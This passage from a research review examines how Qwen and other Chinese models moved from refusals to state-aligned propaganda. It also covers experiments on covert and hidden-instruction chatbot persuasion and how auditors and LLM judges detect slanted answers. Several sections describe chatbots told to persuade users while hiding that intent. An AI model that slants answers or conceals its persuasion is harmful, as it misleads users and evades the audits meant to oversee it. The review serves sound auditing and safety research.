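The result also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the Chinese models' rate was about three times that of the other models on sensitive images and almost ten times on less sensitive ones, though the second ratio is based on only two state-aligned answers from the non-Chinese models. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the extra gap shrinks to 4.70 points and is not statistically significant.

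### Four generations of Qwen vision models

Yang and colleagues included four successive Qwen models, each of which gave 2,412 answers. The median lengths exclude refusals, formatting and closing summaries.

| Model | Parameters | Refusal | State-aligned framing | Median length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7 billion | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
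| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

State-aligned framing rose by 28.2 points from the first model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to the last, Qwen3.5-9B. Yang and colleagues interpret the change across generations as a shift from refusal to reframing, but this can explain at most 9 of those points, even if every prompt that Qwen2-VL-7B refused had produced a state-aligned answer from Qwen3.5-9B. The other 19 or more must come from prompts that Qwen2-VL-7B answered without state-aligned framing. Refusals also more than doubled between the third and fourth generations.

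Four models are too few to establish a trend statistically. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a steady rise gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Still, framing rose at every step as measured by both judges, about sevenfold overall with Opus and fivefold with GPT-5.5. The cause of the rise is harder to establish.

One possibility is that newer models recognise more photographs. A model can't give the official account of an event it doesn't recognise. When the prompt named a subject in text, the nine models gave state-aligned answers 36.5 percent of the time and refused 25.0 percent. When they saw photographs of the same subjects, the rates were 9.8 and 1.4 percent. A newer model with better vision could therefore give more state-aligned answers even if Alibaba had not changed how it trains the model to handle politics.

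This possibility matters because much of the increase must have come from image prompts. Only 312 of each model's 2,412 prompts named a subject without a picture. Even if Qwen3.5-9B gave state-aligned answers to all 312, it must also have given them to at least 23 percent of the image prompts. Qwen2-VL-7B can't have given them to more than 5.5 percent of the image prompts. Comparing the four generations only on prompts that named the subject would remove the effect of better vision.

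Longer answers may also have contributed, since they have more room for a slanted passage and one such passage is enough for an answer to count as framed. But length can't be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues asked "What is happening in this image?" instead of requesting a description, the nine models' answers got slightly shorter, but the framing rate rose from 8.8 to 11.4 percent. The two newest Qwen models showed the largest increases.

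The models also differ in size, and Qwen3.5-9B has a new architecture. By default it reasons before it answers, but the researchers switched this off to make the generations comparable, so its results may differ from what users see with the default settings.

### A smaller series in text

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used text prompts, so better vision can't explain the results. Frank asked each model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese on topics such as Tiananmen and Hong Kong. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers for "steering" from 1 to 5. A 1 means a neutral, informative answer, a 2 means a mild lean towards the Chinese Communist Party, and a 5 means party talking points that deny established facts. The average score excludes refusals.

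| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank describes this as refusal falling from 25 percent to zero while steering rose to the maximum, using the middle generation as the starting point. From the first generation to the last, the number of refused questions fell by only one. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short, scripted replies that the judge labelled as partly refusals. Counting them as refusals would put its refusal rate at 12.5 percent, above that of Qwen2.5-7B.

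The steering score was already 4.33 in the first generation, so it had little room to rise. Human coders found propaganda in 94 percent of the Chinese-language answers they reviewed from Qwen2.5-7B. Propaganda was therefore the usual response in this series from the start, rather than a replacement for refusal.

The samples are so small that a few answers can change the results, as Frank's own screening of 46 models shows. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than parallel questions about the West when there were eight questions of each kind, but the gap fell to 9 points when there were 32 of each.

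Models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, show a different pattern, in which steering rose sharply but refusals did not fall. GLM-4-9B had an average steering score of 1.08 and refused three of the 16 questions. GLM-Z1, a version that Zhipu trained further for reasoning, scored 3.75 and refused four.

Yang and colleagues found little state-aligned framing in older Qwen models, while Frank found a great deal. The prompts probably account for most of the difference. Yang and colleagues mostly asked for neutral descriptions of photographs, with half the prompts in English, while Frank asked hostile questions in Chinese. Perhaps older Qwen models gave the official line mainly when challenged on a sensitive subject, and newer ones also give it when asked to describe a picture. But the studies tested different versions of Qwen, so this is only a guess.

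### Whether the newer answers are harder to notice

Yang and colleagues found more overt endorsement and less use of the quieter strategies in later models, the opposite of what subtler censorship would produce. Among state-aligned answers from the Qwen models, the share with overt endorsement rose from 47 to 75 percent between the first generation and the last, while the share with substitution fell from 74 to 66 percent. Subtler censorship should also have moved Frank's scores from 5 towards 2.

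Multiplying these shares by the framing rates shows that answers with overt endorsement rose from about 2 percent to about 25 percent of all answers, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase in framing. The starting share of 47 percent is somewhat uncertain because it is based on only 116 state-aligned answers.

Some of the published examples from older models are harder to spot. Qwen2-VL-7B described the Tiananmen tanks as a military parade with an atmosphere of "celebration and unity". A reader who did not know the photograph would have no hint that anything was wrong, although the model may have failed to recognise the scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an otherwise ordinary description of a Taiwanese president's inauguration but called the flag "a flag of Taiwan Province", which adopts Beijing's position on the island's status.

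Qwen3.5-9B's framing is more overt. Shown a photograph of detainees in Xinjiang, it called the site a lawful training centre and blamed "external forces" for describing it as a re-education camp. Its answer about a memorial march for Tibetans who had set themselves on fire began with about 900 characters of accurate description, then blamed the "Dalai clique" for inciting such acts. Even a reader who had never heard of these controversies would learn from the answers that they exist. Yang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the endorsement rates are better evidence of the trend.

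Even so, the newer censorship is less visible in a limited sense, because an uninformed reader might well believe the story about the training centre and a search for refusal phrases would miss it. But the comparison is between refusals and propaganda, so it provides little evidence about subtle changes in emphasis.

The study's closest measure of subtler shifts is how often models describe an image accurately, without refusal or state-aligned framing, but leave out key facts. Chinese models gave such answers to 55.3 percent of sensitive images and 43.7 percent of less sensitive ones. For the two non-Chinese models, the rates were almost equal, at 41.3 and 40.7 percent. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, though, the non-Chinese models also left out key facts more often on sensitive images (47.1 versus 39.4 percent). Many of these answers are probably just brief descriptions of the picture. The measure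 also combines all the Chinese models, so it can't show whether this subtler kind of censorship grew from one generation to the next.

### Other reasons why refusals may fall

Developers have also been reducing refusals for reasons that have nothing to do with political control. OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how they trained GPT-5 to give as much help as safety rules allow. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse. The newer method rewards each answer by

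*h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. For example, a bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.1. A full answer that seriously breaks the rules earns nothing, however helpful it is. A partial answer that follows the rules and scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6, so training favours it.

To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. Other developers and researchers are also moving away from bare refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing them with explanations and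 safer alternatives.

The prompts in OpenAI's experiments concerned crime, erotica, hate speech and private information, not politics. But the reward depends on what the rules define as safe. If a developer's rules classed an accurate account of Tiananmen as unsafe, the same formula would give a higher reward to a fluent answer that left the killings out.

Refusals also fell at OpenAI on a wide range of social issues. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them, as OpenAI had said it would, so a fall in refusals is not by itself a sign of capture. GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text also rose substantially in August 2025 without any announcement, so a hosted model can change between generations too.

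Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a filter classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial and its labels are used as rewards. When the company rewarded Qwen3-4B only for safety, the model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing lowered the rate to 5.3 percent.

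One of the filter's categories is "politically sensitive topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. If the filter treated the official account as true, a model trained this way could earn the highest reward by repeating that account. However, the training prompts came from a general collection of harmful requests, and Qwen3-4B is not in either generational series.

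The filter is another possible explanation for the fall in refusals. A company that can block sensitive text with separate software has less need to train its model to refuse. Liu and colleagues point out that such software affects only the provider's own service. If Alibaba shifted from training refusals to filtering text, audits of downloaded models would show fewer refusals even if its own chatbot refused people just as often.

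None of this explains why endorsement rose so much. A developer that only wanted fewer refusals could train its model to describe the Tibetan march blandly. Attacks on the "Dalai clique" must have another cause, such as more official text in the training data or rewards that favour the party's account.

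## Experiments on whether readers notice a slant and are moved by it

Readers of a slanted answer may notice the slant, change their views, or change how much they trust the source. These outcomes need to be measured separately, because a slant can change people's minds whether or not they notice it. In most of the experiments that measured noticing, only a minority of readers noticed the slant, even when it was heavy. But a slant that goes unnoticed may still have little effect, and in the most realistic test so far, it barely changed people's views.

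### How many people notice

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds wrote with an assistant that the researchers had slanted for or against social media. Afterwards, these participants were asked whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10 percent disagreed when the assistant supported their view, and 30 percent when it opposed it.

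These figures may understate how many people noticed, since someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible could still have agreed with the statement. But the slant was not subtle, as independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Fewer people would presumably notice a slant if the model only reordered facts.

Noticing a slant is also different from noticing its influence. Participants whose view the assistant shared were less likely than those it opposed to call it unbalanced, but more likely to say it had affected their argument (34 percent, against about 20 percent). For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat interviewed 19 people who had written with an AI assistant and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers didn't notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the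 text.

People also seem to be worse at spotting slant in the news when it favours their own side. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), both liberals and conservatives were less accurate at telling biased statements from unbiased ones when the statements matched their politics. The users most likely to complain about a captured model are therefore those who oppose its slant, and others may dismiss their complaints as partisan.

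### What it costs to hide the influence

The best figures on concealment come from shopping rather than politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they asked shoppers whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. To calculate the detection accuracy in the table, they took the share of each shopper's named books that were sponsored, gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias, and averaged the scores.

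| How the system promoted sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

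When the chatbot tried to persuade shoppers without any warning, 22.3 percent of them reported some bias. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced this to 14.6 percent, but also halved its influence, measured as the rise above the 20 percent expected by chance.

Someone installing a slant would face this tradeoff between subtlety and influence. For every 100 shoppers, concealment kept about 8 from noticing but led to about 20 fewer sponsored choices. It would benefit the seller only if each shopper who noticed led to the loss of more than about 2.7 such choices. That seems unlikely for e-books, but in politics a single journalist who noticed could expose the slant to everyone.

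In this experiment, roughly a third of shoppers kept their book instead of taking a dollar. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let shoppers choose again, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. People may care much more about hidden influence on their politics than on their choice of novel.

### Slants that work on people who notice them

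*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who notice a chatbot's bias are less swayed by it. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, without being told that it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

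In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, often against their own party's usual position. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who recognised the bias moved as much as those who did not. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to recognise the bias, and those who did may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that awareness offers no protection.

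People used the chatbot much like a search engine for the obscure topics, and about four-fifths began by asking what the topic was. On topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people in a liberal direction. This complicates measuring slant against a neutral model, since hearing about a policy for the first time can change someone's opinion of it.

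### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, the researchers picked the subject that people discussed with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

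Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

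The result is a serious problem for the claim that subtle framing is an especially effective form of capture. The covert chatbot argued a case, which should influence a reader more than a change of emphasis would, so an installer who only moved the construction figures to the start of an answer about rent caps should expect an even smaller effect.

The estimate is imprecise, however. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this, but the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

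The gap between 1 and 21 points also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation was designed to be about the policy, while the covert chatbot could address it only if the subject came up. If only one user in ten raised it, an average shift of 1 point would correspond to 10 points among those who did. Covert argument could therefore be quite persuasive in conversations where the policy comes up and still have little effect overall.

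### Secrecy, advocacy and ordinary slant

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these explanations. Its 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and discussed some of them with a model for three minutes each. In some conversations, the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In others, the researchers chose a model that leaned left or right on the topic and let it talk without such instructions.

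| Experiment | What the model did | Effect on views, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks, whenever the topic arose | About 1 |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 21 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Talked naturally for three minutes | −0.2 (no detectable effect) |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Argued one side for three minutes, on hidden instructions | 10.6 more than natural conversation |

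The hidden instructions had a large effect even though nobody had told the participants about them. Such instructions can therefore make a model strongly persuasive when the conversation is about the policy and the model takes a side. The weak result over eight weeks is more likely due to infrequent or mild argument than to secrecy.

The natural conversations are a better guide to ordinary slant. They had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. But those conversations may have contained little slant. When Aldahoul and colleagues replayed real political questions through several models, other models used as judges classed most of the answers as neutral. A model trained to slant every answer on a subject would probably have an effect somewhere in the wide range between that of an unsteered model and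 that of an advocate.

By contrast, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues, found that brief chats shifted voters' preferences even though nobody had told the models to persuade. Both findings could be right, because the two studies used different models and opinions of a candidate may be easier to change than a position on gun control. On policy questions, the null result from Aldahoul and colleagues deserves more weight, because they designed their experiment to look for this effect and could put a limit on its size.

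### Facts do much of the persuading

The 21-point effect of open argument is in line with other experiments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, a conversation moved support for immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points and opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14. Both effects were larger than a campaign video's.

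Much of this power seems to come from the amount of information that models supply. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could match a model only when they had been coached and the model was limited to human writing speed and length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model instructed to provide facts without trying to persuade still reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, and the researchers could not detect a difference between it and a model that was trying to persuade. A model that had to persuade without evidence did much worse.

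If readers are swayed mainly by the information in a text, omitting facts should influence them more than reordering facts does. Soft censorship would then be a greater concern than the subtle shifts of emphasis that are hardest to detect. This is only an inference, and Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem shows that wording alone can sometimes reverse a choice.

An installer who sticks to true statements may also lose some influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, but instructing them to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories. However, few facts support conspiracy theories. A rent cap has real benefits and costs,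 so a selective but truthful answer about one can draw on many more facts.

### What warnings do

If a slant works better when it is hidden, telling people about it should weaken its effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful.

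Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 percent less persuasion (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

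People who saw this warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. They also reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots and less willingness to use one to challenge their views again. But the chatbot was giving them accurate information, so the warning helped them keep a mistaken belief. An accusation of bias can make an accurate source less persuasive, and an installer could use such accusations against rival models.

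A more general warning worked better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), by Orchinik and Rand. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model tried to change people's views on housing or other political subjects. Some participants first read that language models can have motives of their own and may present information selectively by "emphasizing one side of an issue", which is close to a definition of a framing shift. Overall, warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference beyond the general warning, and trust in AI did not fall significantly.

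In these experiments, about half to three-quarters of the effect remained after participants were warned, which fits Gehlbach and colleagues' assumption that manipulation can still work when people know about it. But participants read the warnings immediately before the conversation, and someone who read a news story about a model's bias months ago might be much less guarded.

The wording of a disclosure probably matters as well. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026), labeling a policy message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. This may be partly because such a label identifies a message's source but gives no reason to think the message is one-sided. That can't be the whole explanation, because the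 warning and "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment did reveal a motive, and they had no significant effect on what people chose.

### Whether a slant costs trust

Many people keep trusting a source that misleads them. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 15 percent of participants whose view the writing assistant opposed said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

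Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, similarly found that AI assistance made people writing about their own political opinions seem more opinionated and more competent. In a further test, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their text more persuasive, when the AI's distortions were greater. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers pointed them out. Users who dislike a model's slant may likewise keep using the model because it is useful.

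### Refusals and slanted answers on the same question

None of these experiments gave some people a refusal and others a slanted answer to the same question, so they do not test the comparison at the centre of the argument for framing. They do suggest a rough benchmark. A bare refusal gives the user no new information about the subject, so its direct effect on their views should be close to that of having no conversation. By that standard, a model that argues a case can change views much more than a refusal can, but Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from a model with an ordinary lean.

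This benchmark leaves out how people react to the refusal itself, such as by becoming distrustful, switching to another model or searching for the withheld fact. The Instagram block in China is only a loose guide to how often chatbot users would react in these ways.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. People could ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar political scandal and get a full account, a refusal, an account without the most damaging fact, or an account with every fact in a slanted order. The researchers would then ask whether anything had seemed wrong, measure each person's opinion and trust, and record who used a search engine. The group given the slanted order would also show whether emphasis has any effect when nothing is missing.

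### Small effects across many users

A shift of 1 percentage point would be nearly impossible to detect in any one person, but among ten million users it would amount to 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote. A captured model could also slant its answers on hundreds of subjects, while Velez and colleagues tested a single policy.

Multiplying in this way may overstate the effect, though, because the covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view of the policy. Someone installing a slant would push everyone the same way and gain little from people who already agreed. If half the users agreed from the start, the estimate of 100,000 would fall to about 50,000.

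The total also depends on how long each shift lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose a model moves its users by 1 point every month and 40 percent of each shift remains a month later. If each shift keeps losing 60 percent of what is left every month, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If the 40 percent that remains after the first month is permanent, the total reaches 5.4 points after the twelfth shift and keeps growing. Aldahoul and colleagues also leave open whether small shifts fade or build up over repeated use.

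Outside experiments, people also hear from friends, news organisations and rival models, which may cancel out a slant or reinforce it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments imply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is already changing political opinion on a large scale, but it is only weak evidence about an effect as small as 1 point. A simple survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling 50 percent support from 51.

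## How well auditors can detect refusals and framing shifts

An auditor can usually find refusals with just a keyword search and a few dozen answers per model. Finding framing shifts requires judging each answer, which neither experts nor AI judges do very reliably. An audit may need thousands of answers to detect a modest slant, and it will normally find one only on subjects the auditor thought to test.

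### What keyword searches and experts find

Yang and colleagues tried simple detectors on the 21,708 answers in their audit of vision-language models. A search for refusal phrases found 73 percent of refusals but only 4.6 percent of answers with state-aligned framing. Three detectors based on wording and length, used together, missed 83.5 percent of the framed answers. They did worst on substitution, such as calling a detention camp a training centre, missing 97.7 percent of cases. An auditor with only these tools would have seen refusals fall between the first and last Qwen generations but missed most of the rise in propaganda.

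These percentages treat an LLM judge's labels as correct, so they leave out any slant that the judge also missed. To check the judge, three experts labelled the same 200 answers. Any two experts agreed about refusal 97.3 percent of the time on average, and about state-aligned framing 65.0 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, which a measure called Gwet's AC1 removes:

AC1 = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

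Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no labels, *c* is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of labels that are "yes". The experts answered yes to the framing question 31.3 percent of the time, so *c* is 0.43 and AC1 is 0.39. For refusal, AC1 is 0.97.

Judging by the published figures, the experts agreed unanimously on whether framing was present in fewer than half of the 200 answers. At least two of them saw it in 41 answers, and exactly one saw it in about 85 more. Framing was therefore either fairly rare or very common in this sample, depending on how many experts have to agree. The experts were looking for official slogans, euphemisms and whataboutism, which are fairly crude forms of framing. They would presumably disagree more about which of several true facts an answer should put first.

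### Why AI judges find too little or too much

A judge's *precision* is the share of its flagged answers that are slanted, and its *recall* is the share of slanted answers that it flags. Measured against the experts' majority view, Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge in the audit, had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.44 for framing. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.46. Yang and colleagues conclude that their judges undercount framing.

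Frank found the opposite problem. One person and several AI judges sorted 96 answers into eight categories, such as accurate, partly factual and evasive. Most of the answers came from models whose internal activity Frank had altered to weaken censorship or safety behaviour. Frank reports that the person labelled 16 percent of the answers evasive, compared with 32 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini labelled an answer evasive and the person did not, the person usually labelled it partly factual, generic or accurate.

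| | Claude Opus 4.7, judging state-aligned framing | Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 200 | 96 |
| Positive according to people | 41 | 15 |
| Flagged by the judge | 21 | 43 |
| Flagged by both | 18 | 14 |
| Precision | 86% | 33% |
| Recall | 44% | 93% |
| False alarms among the other answers | 2% | 36% |

The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. Opus could flag an answer only if it identified a rhetorical strategy that consistently favoured the government, and it had to quote the answer as evidence. This works well for slogans but badly for omissions, because an omission leaves nothing to quote. The experts had similar instructions but also a looser rule of thumb, which was to ask whether official state media would need to edit the answer. Gemini had to choose one category for each answer, and a vague or incomplete answer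 could plausibly fit several.

The two studies also used different judges, answers and human raters, so neither shows that AI judges in general are too lenient or too strict. An auditor has to check the chosen judge against human ratings of the material being audited. Even this check may be inconclusive, because human raters can disagree. Two people agreed almost perfectly about evasion in Frank's 96 answers, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.93, but their score was only 0.40 on another set of answers, in Chinese.

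Other studies differ on how closely AI judges agree with people. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three people and three AI judges rate the political slant of 200 answers. The median human and median AI ratings correlated at 0.85, while individual people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.77 on average. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.63 between people and AI judges, using 100 answers from the condition in which the AI judges agreed least with each other.

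In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people rated 100 answers on a five-point scale for how strongly they endorsed restrictions on rights. The two gave the same rating 56 percent of the time, and an AI judge matched one of them 80 percent of the time and the other 62 percent. A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may be the best available, but it isn't necessarily accurate.

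The way researchers collect human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, annotators saw an earlier AI judge's scores before accepting or correcting them. On the 132 labels they corrected, two newer judges had chance-corrected agreement with the annotators of 0.33 and 0.38. These were probably the hardest cases, which would partly explain the low agreement, but including the accepted labels would raise the measured agreement of any judge that resembled the earlier one.

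Auditors also cannot rely on agreement among several judges. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models with different political leanings and found high agreement between them. The judges then scored three test answers, with averages of 50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one, and 15.5 for the balanced one. All the judges placed the balanced answer moderately to the left of zero, so averaging their scores did not remove the error.

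### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one model refuses or slants its answers more often than another. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Distinguishing a 1 percent refusal rate from a 25 percent rate takes about 27 answers per model. An exact test is safer with counts this small and requires a few more answers.

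For slant, the auditor sees only the rate that the judge reports. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that the judge correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the reported rate and the true rate *p*:

reported rate = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

A judge with recall of 0.44 and specificity of 0.98, close to the figures for Opus, would report a true rate of 5 percent as 4.1 percent and a true rate of 10 percent as 6.2 percent. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 5 points to 2.1, so the sample needed to detect it roughly quadruples.

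| True rates to tell apart | Judge | Reported rates | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 1% and 25% | Perfect | 1% and 25% | 27 |
| Slant, 5% and 10% | Perfect | 5% and 10% | 430 |
| Slant, 5% and 10% | Recall 0.44, no false alarms | 2.2% and 4.4% | 1,030 |
| Slant, 5% and 10% | Recall 0.44, specificity 0.98 | 4.1% and 6.2% | 1,730 |
| Slant, 5% and 10% | Recall 0.93, specificity 0.64 | 38.9% and 41.7% | 4,600 |

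The last row uses Gemini's figures from Frank's comparison. Gemini missed almost nothing, but it would need the largest sample because most of the answers it flagged would be false alarms. When slant is rare, a judge that raises many false alarms can be worse than one that misses half of the slant.

An auditor can collect several thousand answers in a day, so the required samples are practical. Part of the difference between 27 and 1,730 comes from comparing a large gap in refusals with a small gap in slant. A slant that appeared in 25 percent of one model's answers and 1 percent of another's would also be easy to find, even with a weak judge. The harder problem is that nobody has measured recall for pure changes of emphasis. It is probably lower than 0.44.

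The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the auditor repeats each question. If the auditor asks every question ten times and the answers to any one question have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, from 1,730 to about 9,500. Asking more questions is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones.

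Frank's screening of 46 models shows that asking too few questions can mislead. Kimi-K2 was one of several models whose gap between Chinese and Western questions nearly vanished when Frank asked 32 of each kind instead of eight. With only eight, a single answer moves the result by 12.5 points. The gap fell from 75 points to −3 for a version of DeepSeek V3, and from 61 to 0 for MiniMax. Baidu's ERNIE seemed to censor the Western questions more by 50 points in the smaller round, but the Chinese ones more by 74 in the larger round. In that larger round, 29 of the 38 models with usable data had gaps of no more than 10 points.

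Chance alone is unlikely to explain the early results, which Frank attributes to noise. Even a model that censored half the questions of each kind would show a gap of at least 75 points in a given direction only about once in 480 tries. The first eight questions may have been unrepresentative, or technical errors may have been counted as censorship. Asking more questions of the same unusual kind would not have fixed either problem.

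### Correcting for a judge's errors

If an auditor knows how often the judge errs, the relation between reported and true rates can be reversed. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the corrected rate is

(reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Opus flagged 10.9 percent of all answers in the audit by Yang and colleagues. Correcting for its recall of 0.44 and specificity of 0.98 raises the rate to about 21 percent. The recall estimate is based on only 41 answers, so the true recall could plausibly be from 0.30 to 0.59. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate between 16 and 32 percent.

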